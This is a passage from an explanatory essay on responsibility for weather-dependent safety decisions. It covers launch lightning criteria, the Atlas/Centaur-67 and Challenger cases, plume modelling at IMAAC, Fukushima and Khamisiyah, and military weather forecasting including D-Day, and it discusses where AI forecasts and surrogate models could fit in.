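The launch operator, the company or agency that launches the rocket, must have "clear and convincing evidence" that none of the criteria is violated. This wording is meant to compel the approach to missing data that Willett and colleagues call "Prove It's Safe", in which the weather is unacceptable unless the data show that there is no violation. They contrast it with "Prove It's Dangerous", in which the weather is acceptable unless the data show a violation.

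If the officers know only that the layer in the example is between 1.3 and 1.6 km thick, and they have no usable radar, "Prove It's Safe" forbids the launch, while "Prove It's Dangerous" would allow it. Under the cost-loss rule, with a threshold of about 0.6%, a launch director who cannot tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 2% is also better off waiting. When the officers can't tell which of several criteria applies to a cloud, the launch must satisfy all those that might apply.

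If an AI weather model gave a 97% chance of no violation, the operator would have no official threshold to compare it with, because the standard sets no percentage for "clear and convincing".

The standard also prohibits operators from switching off instruments "to create the appearance of meeting a requirement". Operators have an incentive to do this because the same instrument can either permit or prevent a launch. A low field-mill reading can shorten the wait after nearby lightning, while a high reading near the flight path stops the countdown. An operator who uses field mills to gain launch opportunities must also act on readings that prevent a launch, and an operator who uses radar must count every echo in the relevant volume. The rule leaves a gap because Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations do not generally require launch sites to install field mills. A site without them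 cannot use the exceptions, but the rule on surface fields does not apply to it either.

If an operator used an AI model to gain launch opportunities, the same principle would forbid running it several times and reporting only the most favourable result. It is less clear whether a forecast counts as one of the standard's "procedures", because its examples all concern measurements.

### What an AI-based criterion would have to prove

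An operator may propose an alternative criterion, and would have to do so to use an AI-based rule. It must demonstrate "clearly and convincingly" that the alternative is at least as safe as the criterion it replaces. For commercial launches, the FAA may call in outside experts to judge the case. At the Cape, Space Launch Delta 45's *Weather Support* (2025) requires NASA and the Space Force to coordinate any change to the weather criteria before anyone applies it.

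Relaxing a launch weather rule can take years of research. For the anvil rule, researchers flew an aircraft with field mills through clouds in 2000 and 2001, analysed the results until 2005, and then obtained a new exception based on radar. Roeder and McNamara expected it to improve launch opportunities under anvil clouds by 30% on average and to save $75,000 a year. On the same flights, researchers found potentially dangerous electric fields where the radar echo was close to 5 dBZ. Officers had been treating 10 dBZ as the edge of a cloud, so the limit was lowered to 0 dBZ in 2003.

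When the panel later tested radar limits for these exceptions, its nominal standard was that the chance of the field in a cloud exceeding a set value should be less than 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this by counting alone would take 30,000 independent measurements with no exceedances. The panel instead fitted statistical curves to the fields it had measured and estimated the small probabilities from the tails of those curves. Developers of an AI-based criterion would need similar measurements from inside clouds their model had classed as safe. Launch records could not supply these measurements because they cover only permitted launches.

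"At least as safe" is also hard to define when nobody has measured how safe the existing rule is. The 15-minute wait and 5-mile radius for field-mill readings come from a committee that studied the Atlas/Centaur accident of 1987 and gave no specific reason for either number in its report. The Lightning Advisory Panel has reviewed both repeatedly and believes they are safe, though relatively little data supports them directly. An AI-based rule might therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof than the rule it replaced. That seems reasonable while the old rule has a clean record, which NASA says extends to 2023.

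### A countdown at the Cape

Launch weather officers begin issuing forecasts three or four days before a launch. The forecasts give a probability of violation, which covers the ten lightning criteria and most of the limits the rocket company sets for its vehicle, such as surface wind, temperature and rain. It excludes upper-level wind shear, solar activity and conditions where the company will recover its hardware. The day before one planned Atlas V launch, the Space Force forecast a 5% probability of violation and named the cumulus rule as the main concern.

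A launch can still go ahead after a violation during the launch window if the weather clears before the window closes. In *Facilitating the Use of Environmental Information for Space Launch Decisions*, Boyd, Harms and colleagues from the 45th Weather Squadron counted 494 countdowns between October 1988 and August 2000. Weather scrubbed 89 of them, about half of all scrubs. Another 50 ended in a launch after a weather delay, so the rocket still flew that day in 36% of the countdowns that weather scrubbed or delayed.

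On launch day, a launch weather team takes over. When the paper was written, the team usually had five members: a lead launch weather officer, a deputy for radar and lightning systems, a deputy for the reconnaissance aircraft, the head of range weather operations, and the squadron's commander or director of operations. The Washington Examiner describes judging the depth and temperature of the clouds as one of the hardest jobs of the day. The aircraft flies into the clouds to measure both.

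The team must agree unanimously that no criterion is violated. This reduces the chance of missing a violation but increases the chance of an unnecessary scrub. If each of five officers had an 80% chance of spotting a violation, and they worked independently, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if each had a 5% chance of objecting wrongly, at least one would do so in 23% of safe countdowns (1 − 0.95⁵). Officers look at the same screens and talk to each other, so both effects are weaker in practice. If they all relied on the same AI forecast, unanimity would offer little protection against an error in it.

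The result is "green" if all the criteria hold and "red" if any does not. The lead officer speaks for the team and immediately reports a red to the flight control officer, who takes action. Meanwhile, range safety staff make their own checks for toxic gas and blast, and the rocket company calculates whether its vehicle can withstand the winds aloft. The launch decision authority hears only red or green about the criteria, but the team can display its data so the launch director understands the situation. A red can come very late, and in one countdown a weather officer called a stop with 97 seconds left (Ray, 2017, *Weather causes Atlas 5 countdown hold*).

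### How firm the veto is

The customer decides whether to launch, but the weather officers can stop a launch, and their authority to do so is strongest for the lightning criteria. Space Launch Delta 45 applies these criteria to every vehicle that launches from the Cape and its neighbouring sites. Space Force safety requirements and the FAA's rules for commercial launches both refer to NASA's lightning standard. NASA's catalogue lists the standard as non-mandatory, and a NASA programme may adapt the requirements with formal approval from the agency's technical authority, so the obligation at the Cape comes largely from the range and the FAA.

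The rocket company sets the limits on surface wind, temperature and rain, and is responsible if those limits are wrong. The weather officers report when conditions exceed them.

If the weather team identifies a lightning hazard that none of the ten criteria covers, it must report the hazard to the final approval authority for the launch, who decides whether it endangers the rocket and must not launch if it does. Older lists included this as a separate criterion, the "Good Sense" rule. Willett and colleagues use it to stress that the weather team and the operator are ultimately responsible for lightning safety and can't just apply the written rules. Under this rule, the weather team could report an AI warning of an unusual hazard during a countdown without anyone changing the criteria. But the rule does not specify whether uncertainty about a hazard should count for or against launching.

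A veto also has little effect if a superior can override it. Up to 1988, launch directors issued an average of two waivers of launch criteria per space shuttle launch. The National Academies panel blamed the waivers on poor data about the actual risks, which tempted directors to waive the rules when conditions looked marginal. It feared that the much stricter rules then being introduced would block so many launches that directors would have to waive them. A waiver moves the decision from the people who wrote the rule to one person under pressure on launch day. The field-mill flights were a better solution because they gave the panel evidence for relaxing the rules in advance.

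### Atlas/Centaur-67

On 26 March 1987, an Atlas-Centaur rocket was ready to launch a military communications satellite while thunderstorms covered much of central Florida. According to *Weather and launch failures*, a Space Review essay on the accident that followed, the rules barred the rocket from flying through a thunderstorm, close to recent lightning, or through cloud more than 5,000 feet (1.5 km) thick if any part of the cloud was at freezing temperature.

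The team could not check the cloud rule properly. Bad weather kept the reconnaissance aircraft on the ground, lightning drove the observation helicopters away, and the team lacked the radar data it needed. It therefore estimated the cloud's thickness and temperature from balloon data, which required several risky assumptions. In an example of "Prove It's Dangerous" reasoning, the team reported that the weather was acceptable because the estimates did not prove that the cloud broke the rule.

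NASA and the Air Force had better evidence available from their field mills at the Cape, the largest such network in the world. The launch criteria for this rocket did not include the network's readings, although the shuttle had an electric-field rule. Willett and colleagues think the team would not have cleared the weather for launch if it had taken the readings seriously.

According to the essay, the Air Force meteorologist finally said "Okay, I'm go if you are." The essay gives no source, but if the quote is accurate, it shows how a launch decision could end up being made by nobody. The meteorologist had no vote on whether to launch. His job was to say whether the weather met the rules, but he passed that question back to the people relying on him to answer it, and they treated his reply as the answer.

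It was also unclear who those people were. The Air Force had bought the satellite for the Navy, and NASA had bought the rocket for the Air Force. General Dynamics, the rocket's manufacturer, claimed that the launch was a commercial effort under its own control. An Air Force test director was present but had much less authority than the title normally carried. The Air Force leaders, the NASA staff and the weather experts sat in different buildings.

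About 48 seconds after liftoff, the rocket triggered a lightning flash to the ground. According to Christian, Mazur and colleagues (1989), in *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*, the current sent a false signal into the guidance computer's wiring, which altered the computer's memory. The rocket swerved, and the force of the air broke it apart.

Four days later, Jon Busse, the head of the review board, gave the Los Angeles Times and other reporters the preliminary view that the team had not violated the launch restrictions. Sixteen minutes before launch, lightning had struck the ground 17.8 miles from the pad, well outside the limit, which he gave as five miles (three in the essay). Willett and colleagues, drawing on the investigations and later analyses, are more critical. They call the old criteria very deficient but blame the accident more on poor training and checking, and they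 believe a rigorous check of even those criteria would have stopped the launch.

Busse's statement and this verdict can be reconciled. Nobody had shown that the rocket would break a rule, because the necessary measurements were missing. The weather team was at fault for reporting conditions as acceptable when it did not know whether they were, and so were the launch officials if they accepted a conditional answer to a factual question. NASA and the Air Force were responsible for the confused chain of command and for leaving their best instruments out of the rules. The essay criticizes the investigations for concentrating on the weather officer's "go", and on this evidence he deserves only part of the blame.

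The reforms dealt with several of these failures. A committee proposed new criteria in 1988, including limits on field-mill readings, and the Air Force and NASA set up the group that became the Lightning Advisory Panel. The requirement for clear and convincing evidence also dates from the accident. The National Academies panel found that weather support for NASA was split among groups that reported to different parts of the agency. NASA had already created a Weather Support Office, and the panel urged it to give the office clear authority and a sufficient budget.

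### Challenger

Fourteen months before the Atlas/Centaur loss, the space shuttle Challenger broke up after a launch in unusually cold weather, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, discussed the cold with NASA by teleconference. Nearly half of the boosters recovered from earlier flights had shown joint problems, which seemed to get worse as the temperature fell. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C).

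The Space Review recounts that the company withdrew the recommendation under pressure from NASA. NASA had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, and their data showed a worrying pattern but did not prove it. The air temperature was below freezing by the next morning.

The shuttle had no temperature criterion for launch, so the launch team could not have violated one. A general NASA requirement said vehicles had to withstand 31°F, and the boosters had a design limit of 40°F, but nobody had turned either number into a condition for launch. If there had been a written limit of 53°F and a duty to show that conditions met it, NASA would have had to make the case for launching, instead of the engineers having to make the case against it. Atlas/Centaur-67 did have a suitable rule, but its launch team still reversed the burden of proof.

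Today's lightning criteria would not have helped Challenger, because they don't cover cold booster joints. When no rule covers a hazard, stopping the launch still depends on someone speaking up and someone with authority listening. NASA now has formal procedures for dissent.

### Where AI forecasts come in

AI forecasts have reached launch planning. Atmo, which produces AI weather forecasts, has worked with the 45th Weather Squadron and advertises an improvement of up to 50%. This is the company's own figure for the best case, so it gives little idea of the usual improvement or of how useful the forecasts are for applying lightning rules.

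Errors at this stage waste time and money but don't lead to the loss of a rocket. If the forecast probability of a weather-rule violation is too low, the company fuels the rocket and the weather team then scrubs the launch. If it is too high, the company may postpone a launch on a day that turns out fine, and no later check corrects the mistake. A reviewer can find the forecasts that were too optimistic in scrub records, but has to look up the weather on days when nobody tried to launch to find the ones that were too pessimistic.

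Researchers at Purdue University trained classifiers, programs that sort weather conditions into go and no-go. The classifiers were weaker on the no-go cases, which matter for safety. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In the squadron's count of 494 countdowns, a program that always output "go" would have been right 82% of the time but missed all 89 weather scrubs.

Past decisions are also an imperfect guide to danger, because a no-go may have resulted from a missing measurement or one officer's doubts rather than a dangerous cloud. A classifier trained on these decisions learns to predict what a weather team will decide. Its predictions are useful for planning, but they are not independent evidence that a cloud is safe.

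There is no public case of an AI model making the final check of whether a launch criterion is met. The Space Force's 2025 instruction assigns this check to trained launch weather officers, and NASA's standard also calls for trained weather personnel. The main obstacle is missing data, which a better model would not fix. In 1988 the National Academies panel said the space programme most urgently needed current observations and forecasts for the next two hours or less, and noted that the quality of the observations often limited that of the forecasts.

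A forecast can still be decisive on launch day if it leads someone to take another measurement. In November 1985, an Atlas rocket at Vandenberg was about three hours from launch, with good weather and acceptable winds aloft. The Air Force meteorologist told the test director that the winds would change radically within an hour or so and recommended releasing an optional last balloon. The director agreed over loud protests from his colleagues. The balloon's data arrived 15 minutes before the planned liftoff and showed that the winds were 18% above what the rocket could withstand.

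An AI forecast could serve the same purpose, and an officer who ignored its warning would have to explain why nobody released a balloon or sent up the aircraft. A reassuring forecast is more dangerous, because an officer who accepted one in place of a missing cloud measurement would repeat the mistake of the team that relied on balloon estimates in 1987.

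## Planning for toxic, radioactive and other hazardous releases

Weather officers can apply the lightning rules by measuring existing clouds with instruments, but safety staff planning for an exploding rocket or a leaking railcar have no release to measure yet. They rely on a plume model to calculate where gas, smoke or radioactive material would travel and how concentrated it would be. Many of the people at risk had no say in the launch or the shipment.

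### From leak to casualty estimate

The modeller first specifies what is escaping, how fast, from what height and how hot it is, since a hot cloud rises before it spreads. Wind speed and direction come from instruments or a weather model. The wind carries the material away while turbulence mixes it with clean air, so the plume widens and thins as it travels. The modeller calculates doses from the concentration and the time people spend in the plume, then combines them with a population map to estimate casualties.

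The simplest plume model is the Gaussian plume, which assumes a steady leak and a steady wind over flat ground. For a leak at ground level, the concentration at ground level is

C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−y² / 2σy²)

Here Q is the release rate, u is the wind speed and y is the sideways distance from the plume's centreline. σy and σz, the plume's sideways and vertical spread, grow with distance from the leak, and faster in turbulent air than in still air. For a source at height H, the modeller multiplies the result by exp(−H² / 2σz²), which lowers the concentration on the ground near the source.

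Suppose a tank leaks 1 kg of gas per second into a wind of 5 m/s. At a distance of 5 km, typical values for an overcast day in open country are 330 m for σy and 100 m for σz. The concentration on the centreline is then 1/(π × 5 × 330 × 100) kg/m³, or about 1.9 mg/m³. If 0.5 mg/m³ is dangerous, the danger zone at that distance extends about 540 m to either side of the centreline.

If the forecast wind direction was wrong by 10°, the plume's centre passes 870 m from its mapped position. A town on the forecast centreline gets 0.06 mg/m³, about a thirtieth of the predicted concentration, while a village 870 m to one side gets the full 1.9 mg/m³. The predicted and actual danger zones, each nearly 1.1 km wide, overlap by only about 200 m. At this distance, the error in direction matters much more than doubling the leak, which would widen the zone by about 130 m on each side.

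The error also makes the casualty estimate wrong. Half an hour at 1.9 mg/m³ is a dose of 58 milligram-minutes per cubic metre. If that dose would injure 1% of the people exposed and 2,000 people live in the town, the model would predict 20 injuries there. The true number in the town would be close to zero, and the injuries would happen in the village, which nobody had warned.

A map based on a single forecast does not show this risk. If errors in wind direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10°, the town on the centreline has a 46% chance of being in the danger zone and the village has a 30% chance. Under the cost-loss rule, an official whose threshold for evacuation is 25% should evacuate both. The modeller is responsible for giving the official those two probabilities, and the official for choosing the threshold.

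### Who does what at a launch range

At Cape Canaveral, the decision authority receives a safety assessment as well as the red or green report on the launch weather criteria. As Boyd and colleagues described the process around 2000, the weather squadron gave range safety staff output from national numerical weather models and readings from local instruments. The staff then ran models of toxic clouds and blast, and advised the decision authority whether people on and off the base would be safe.

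The range had far more wind data than most places where a toxic release might happen. It had 44 towers with weather sensors, and it was testing five radar profilers, 10 to 15 km apart, that measured the wind between 120 m and 3 km above the ground every ten minutes. The profilers were intended partly to provide wind data for emergency toxic calculations.

The 2025 instruction from Space Launch Delta 45 keeps this division of work. The squadron supplies weather data for the safety office's "physics models" of toxic clouds, debris and distant focusing overpressure, in which layers of air bend a blast wave back to the ground far from the explosion. The squadron must also recommend which weather model the safety staff should use in these calculations. A forecaster can therefore change the calculated danger zone without running a plume model. The launch weather officer includes the recommendation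 in the pre-launch forecast email, so a review board can find out who chose the model.

NASA's neighbouring Kennedy Space Center has its own toxic model, which also uses the squadron's data. The instruction requires users of that model to coordinate with the squadron's operations centre before they change or delete any weather data. Otherwise, if a user changed the wind direction by 10°, an investigator might not be able to tell whose error had moved the predicted plume. The rule does not cover other inputs, such as the amount of propellant.

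For launches that carry radioactive material, the squadron gives the US Department of Energy weather information on launch day for calculating a radioactive plume if there is an accident. It may also send two people to Kennedy's Radiological Control Center.

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the company that holds a commercial launch licence is responsible for public safety. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US launch licensing now comes under the same part of these regulations. A company whose rocket uses toxic propellants can comply with the toxic-hazard rule by containing the hazard, which means either preparing to evacuate people or launching only when the wind would keep the gas away from them. Alternatively, it can carry out a risk assessment to show that the danger to the public is within the FAA's limits. It must also tell the FAA which plume model it uses.

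The company can hire a federal launch site to do the analysis. The FAA's guidance document *Toxic Hazards* (2024) notes that federal sites often leave out the estimate of how much material could escape, so the company has to supply it. If the company reports only half the propellant on board, the range may run its plume model correctly and still get concentrations that are half what they should be. The company would be at fault for that error, but a bad wind forecast could be the squadron's fault, even though the licence makes the company responsible to the FAA for the whole launch.

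The same federal rules help an investigator tell these errors apart afterwards. The eCFR requires the company to define who may give a "go" or "no go", by name or position, and to record the safety-critical communication channels during the countdown. After an accident, the company must preserve the data and activate emergency services to protect the public, taking toxic plumes into account and evacuating people if necessary.

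### Who does what in a civil emergency

Few towns away from a launch range have a plume modeller on duty, but any federal, state, local, tribal or territorial official in the United States can phone the Interagency Modeling and Atmospheric Assessment Center (IMAAC) for a free plume forecast. The *IMAAC Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the programme, which is managed by its publisher, the federal disaster agency FEMA. Specialists at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense, staff the technical hub around the clock. NOAA designates the weather forecast that the plume calculation should start from. The hub aims to deliver a first map within 30 minutes, then sends a version that the participating agencies have checked.

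For nuclear and radiological releases, the main modelling centre is the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC), which began operating in 1979 during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It maps the affected area before monitoring teams arrive, then refines the map with their measurements, according to ORAU's *Use of Environmental Monitoring Data to Support Public Health Decision Making*, an interview about radiation emergencies. The early maps can guide protective measures. Officials have little choice but to rely on the model in the first hours, but they would bear much more responsibility if they still followed the first map after measurements had contradicted it.

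Neither centre orders evacuations. FEMA calls IMAAC's maps the "federal position" on the hazard, and they are meant to help responders make decisions. State laws generally give governors and local officials the power to order an evacuation.

The 30-minute target limits what those officials can do with a map, because a wind of 5 m/s carries gas 9 km in half an hour. Anyone closer than that downwind may already be in the plume when the first map arrives, so the local incident commander has to act without it. The maps are more useful when there is warning. In 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey disabled the cooling at the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, which stored organic peroxides that become unstable when warm. IMAAC modelled possible releases, helped check the evacuation zone and issued nine updates over six days.

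The source can also be a matter of judgement. When a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, 38 cars left the track and the fire damaged 12 more. The Environmental Protection Agency's regional office activated IMAAC. After those involved agreed that vinyl chloride was probably the most dangerous chemical on board, the hub modelled the burning of five railcars of it and used the chemical reaction to calculate how much hydrogen chloride and phosgene, both toxic gases, the fire would produce. It issued ten updates in four days. In the Gaussian formula, burning twice as much in the same time would double every concentration, so the people who chose five cars influenced the map as much as the weather model did.

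IMAAC also resolves conflicts between the agencies' models before it issues a product, so that responders get consistent information. A fire chief who receives three contradictory maps may lose time choosing between them. But if the models differ on which side of town is in danger, that difference is useful information, and a single map hides it. Because IMAAC sees all the results, it is responsible for passing on any difference that could change the decision.

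### Fukushima: predictions that nobody used

Japan had a plume model for nuclear accidents, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI), to help people evacuate to safe areas. It produced predictions in the early days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, but the government did not publish them. Some people fled to places where radiation was higher, according to the Japan Times editorial *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012). The science ministry, which was in charge of SPEEDI, published a report in July 2012 that tried to justify withholding the predictions.

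The accident had cut off the plant data that SPEEDI needed to estimate how much radioactive material was escaping, so its operators could only assume a standard amount. In the Gaussian formula, the release rate Q multiplies every concentration equally, so without it nobody can calculate a dose or decide how far from the plant people need to evacuate. But the direction of the plume does not depend on Q, so a map for an assumed release of one unit still shows which way the material would go and which evacuation routes to avoid.

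The timing of the release was also uncertain, but that was a weak reason for the ministry to publish nothing, because residents were choosing routes anyway and had even less to go on. Since the wind changes, a map for the wrong hour might send people into the plume. It is therefore better to publish maps for several hours with a clear warning, and to update them as measurements come in.

The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations treated the matter as a failure of emergency management. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* lists the use of SPEEDI and the evacuation orders among the problems, and its interim report had already made recommendations on how to use the system. The ministry was responsible for withholding the predictions. The national authorities who directed the evacuation were responsible for failing to ask for them, or for failing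 to use them if they had them. We can't blame the people who ran the model for the missing plant data, or local residents for following a route that nobody had warned them about.

### Khamisiyah: a reconstruction that claimed too much

In March 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, US troops blew up a large Iraqi ammunition depot at Khamisiyah. Some of the rockets there contained the nerve agents sarin and cyclosarin. UN inspectors found evidence of this in October 1991, and US intelligence and the Department of Defense learned of it the next month but took no action. The department first publicly acknowledged in June 1996 that US troops had destroyed chemical weapons. It then used conventional weather and plume models to try to work out who might have been exposed.

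The count grew quickly, as GAO's *Gulf War Illnesses* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, recounts:

| Date of estimate | Basis | US troops |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Took part in demolishing one bunker | 300–400 |
| September 1996 | Within 25 km of the depot | 5,000 |
| October 1996 | Within 50 km | 20,000 |
| July 1997 | Potentially exposed, by the first plume analysis | 98,910 |
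| 2000 | Potentially exposed, by a revised analysis | 101,752 |

GAO found serious weaknesses at almost every step behind the last two figures, despite their apparent precision. An expert panel said that modellers had used "essentially, guesses" for the amount of nerve agent released and how long the release took. The estimated number of rockets differed from the number that UN inspectors found by a factor of five or six. The agent had also decayed, from 55% purity in early January 1991, according to Iraqi records, to 10% in a sample tested in October. The CIA assumed about 50% for March and called its method conservative. A simple exponential curve through the two measurements gives about 38%, so the CIA seems to have chosen a value that implies a larger release.

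The wind data were also poor. Iraq had stopped sending weather observations to the World Meteorological Organization in 1981. The nearest surface wind readings came from 80 to 90 km away, and the nearest upper-air readings from about 200 km away. One of the weather models, which was still under development, gave surface winds at a half to a third of the speeds observed at five stations in the region. Halving the wind speed doubles both the concentration in the Gaussian formula and the time the plume takes to reach people.

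The department's models also underestimated the height of plumes from wartime bombing, and GAO concluded that this made the modeled hazard areas too small. A higher plume leaves less material on the ground nearby, but it can travel farther before its material mixes down, and it may meet different winds.

The Defense Department's two main plume models, HPAC and VLSTRACK, would have produced conflicting predictions even with better data. In a 1998 comparison, their predictions for the same event differed by factors of 5 to 1,000. A department panel found large differences even when the source and weather inputs were as simple and as nearly identical as possible. VLSTRACK's developers had designed it mainly to predict immediate injuries from chemical weapons, not the effects of low doses far away. A scientific review found that HPAC's central component was better suited to distances of about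 10 km than to long-range transport.

The error then affected medical research. Two studies, one from the Defense Department and one from the Department of Veterans Affairs, compared hospitalisation and death rates among troops under the modelled plume with those among other troops. They found no association with exposure. But a model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the Defense Department had also used, gave a much larger plume that covered partly different troops. Putting troops in the wrong group can hide a real effect. Suppose exposure doubles the rate of an illness from 5% to 10%. If 30% of the people in each group belong in the other, the measured rates will be 8.5% and 6.5%, and the apparent increase will shrink from 100% to about 30%.

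GAO recommended that neither department use the plume results in further studies of this kind, and that the Defense Department stop modelling the Iraqi sites. Veterans Affairs agreed. The Defense Department agreed that the modelling should stop but stood by its results, according to GAO's record of the responses. It said that outside experts had found its work sound and that GAO had evaluated only historical models. It also said that GAO put too much trust in the Livermore model, which an independent analysis had judged less capable, and that epidemiologists understood the assumptions behind the data.

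The department may be right about the Livermore model, but GAO's argument doesn't depend on that, because HPAC and VLSTRACK also disagreed with each other and nobody had measurements from Khamisiyah that could show which was more accurate. The department accepted an end to the modelling on the grounds that uncertainties would remain even with improved models. That is hard to reconcile with treating the existing results as good enough to separate exposed troops from unexposed ones.

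The Defense Department and the CIA were responsible for choosing the models and for presenting their output as a count of people. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also share the blame for the years of inaction after November 1991. The two departments that funded the medical studies were responsible for using an uncertain map to classify each soldier as exposed or unexposed. The weather modellers could not have recovered observations that Iraq never reported, but they had a duty to make the resulting uncertainty clear. The troops who set the charges acted on what they had been told about the depot.

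HPAC is still in use, and training slides from IMAAC (2018) list it among the centre's tools. GAO's findings are about the 1990s versions, so they don't show that today's version is unreliable.

### Where AI could enter

A plume map could use an AI wind forecast without any change to the plume model. NOAA, which already runs AI weather models, chooses the forecast that IMAAC starts from. The weather squadron at the Cape could recommend an AI model to the safety office. Neither the fact sheet nor the 2025 instruction mentions or rules out choosing an AI model.

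An AI ensemble that takes little compute could help officials avoid relying on a single map. The hub could run the plume model once for each of 31 forecasts and count how often each community falls within the danger zone. If the town is in the zone in 14 runs and the village in 9, the official sees 45% for the town and 29% for the village, instead of a line drawn between the two. These percentages would still need checking against real winds, because ensemble members share errors and a global model's grid is too coarse to show how the wind turns within 5 km of a leak.

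Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate plume models so that predictions run faster. The networks save time when they replace detailed models that follow air around hills and buildings, but they save little over the Gaussian formula, which a computer evaluates almost instantly. A network trained on another model's output also reproduces that model's errors. A developer who trained one network on HPAC as it was in 1998 and another on VLSTRACK could have reported a tiny error for each, measured against the model it imitated, while the two networks disagreed by a factor of 5 or more. Only a comparison with measured releases would show how accurate either network was, and GAO criticized the Khamisiyah work partly because its field tests did not realistically reproduce the original demolition.

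AI tools for source estimation work in the opposite direction, from sensor readings back to the leak. Rearranging the Gaussian formula for a sensor on the centreline gives

Q = π u σy σz × C

In the earlier example, a sensor on the forecast centreline reads only 0.06 mg/m³ because the wind is 10° off the forecast direction. Anyone who trusts the forecast will calculate a leak of about 0.03 kg per second, when the true rate is 1 kg per second. A neural network given the same reading and the same wrong wind direction cannot distinguish a small leak from a large one whose plume mostly misses the sensor. A second sensor to one side would distinguish the two, whatever the method of calculation.

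No public document on IMAAC or the launch range names an AI plume model or an AI source estimator in operational use. The 2018 slides and the 2023 fact sheet list only conventional tools, and the 2025 instruction refers to physics models. These documents are too old or too general to rule out current use, but they also contain no operational record of speed or error that an official could use to judge such a tool.

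A launch company that wanted to use an AI plume model would have to name it in its licence application. If the FAA also treated the model as safety-critical software, a team independent of the developers would have to test it, and the company would have to document what each released version contained. Retraining produces a new version, so the company could not replace the model with a retrained one between launches without documenting the change. When a town phones IMAAC, the hub and its member agencies choose the model, not the fire chief who receives the map.

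## Battlefield weather and the commander's decision

Postponing a launch usually costs only money, but a military commander who waits may lose surprise or give the enemy time to bring up reinforcements. In the cost-loss rule, this means that C, the cost of waiting, can be almost as large as L, the loss from attacking in bad weather. If postponing an attack would lead to half as many deaths as attacking in bad weather, the threshold for postponing is a 50% chance of bad weather, and the commander should go ahead even if the chance is 40%. Commanders therefore can't adopt "Prove It's Safe" as a general rule.

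### From a forecast to an order

The US Air Force forecasts the weather for its own units, the Space Force and the Army. Its *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-59, Weather Operations* (2025) divides this work into two functions. "Characterization" means describing the past, present and future weather, which the 557th Weather Wing in Nebraska does centrally. "Exploitation" means working out how that weather will affect a particular mission, which small teams of forecasters usually do alongside the people planning it.

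Suppose an Army division wants to land soldiers by helicopter at night, at a site 1,500 metres above sea level. The staff weather officer, an Air Force forecaster who works in the division's headquarters, compares the forecast with the limits for the mission. These numbers are invented:

| Condition at the landing site | Caution | Stop | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | below 5 km | below 3 km | 4 km, in dust |
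| Cloud base | below 300 m | below 150 m | 900 m |
| Temperature | above 22°C | above 28°C | 20°C |

The Army is responsible for the weather limits, which depend on its aircraft, its crews' training and its plan, while the Air Force is responsible for the forecast. The weather officer relates the forecast to those limits. Army pilots who judged a competition between weather teams told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was the part they cared about, and that they wanted each briefing to answer the question "so what?"

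For the temperature, the answer comes from the density of the air:

ρ = P / (R × T)

Here ρ is the density, P the pressure, R a constant and T the temperature in kelvins. If the night turns out to be 25°C (298 K) instead of the forecast 20°C (293 K), the air is 1.7% less dense. At a given rotor speed and blade angle, lift falls in proportion to density, so a helicopter that could have taken off at 9,000 kg must take off about 150 kg lighter, roughly the weight of one soldier with equipment. The engine also loses power in warm air, which lowers the limit further. A five-degree error that would hardly matter to most civilians could therefore leave every helicopter overloaded.

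Visibility is the larger worry. The weather officer estimates a 30% chance that it will be below 3 km, falling to 10% if the helicopters leave three hours later. Under the doctrine, forecasters should state how confident they are, because leaders use this when they "assess and manage risk". The commander has to weigh the lower risk from dust against three fewer hours of darkness. Dust might also help by hiding the helicopters from the enemy.

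The doctrine has no explicit rule about who may accept the risk, so the Army's general risk-management rules apply. The staff first reduce the risk as far as they can, and then a commander whose rank matches the remaining risk decides whether to accept it. A battalion commander may be able to approve a moderate risk, while an extremely high one goes to a general. A forecast that understates the chance of dust can therefore make the mission look safer than it is and leave the decision with someone too junior to make it.

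Responsibility is also split between the services. The Air Force keeps command of the weather staff who work with the Army, although it may delegate tactical control to the Army unit. A 2021 joint regulation (AFI 15-157 in the Air Force, AR 115-10 in the Army) sets out each service's duties, but no single Army organisation oversees the Army's part. The division commander can question the weather officer but can't order the 557th Weather Wing to use a different model.

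### The D-Day forecast

General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, could land in Normandy on 5, 6 or 7 June 1944, when the moon and tides were suitable. The next suitable tides were about two weeks later. His chief weather adviser, Group Captain James Stagg, had to produce one forecast from the views of the British Met Office, Royal Navy and US Army Air Forces teams.

The teams disagreed about 5 June. The American team searched old weather maps for patterns like the current one and was optimistic. The Met Office team relied more on physical reasoning about how storms develop and expected strong winds and low cloud. Stagg advised against the 5th, and early on 4 June Eisenhower postponed the landing by a day, although some of the ships had already sailed. That evening Stagg predicted a short break in the weather. Eisenhower provisionally chose 6 June and confirmed the order early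 the next morning. In later decades, the forecasters argued in print about which team deserved the credit.

The American team's error about 5 June is no evidence against AI weather models, which also predict from past weather but learn from vastly more data. The case is more useful as an example of a commander who couldn't check a forecast or judge between the methods himself, but had tested his adviser. In the weeks before the landing, Eisenhower had Stagg give practice forecasts at regular meetings and could compare them with the weather that followed. He could also question Stagg, who had heard the teams argue and knew how uncertain the forecast was.

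Before the landing, Eisenhower wrote a short note to release if it failed. It ended: "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." In the draft, he crossed out "This particular operation" and wrote "My decision to attack", which he said was based on the best information available.

In his note, Eisenhower accepted the blame for the decision, which would have protected Stagg from becoming a scapegoat. But if a storm had wrecked the landing, the Allies would still have needed to find out why Stagg preferred one team's forecast to another's. When a commander takes all the blame, an inquiry may stop before anyone has found the error.

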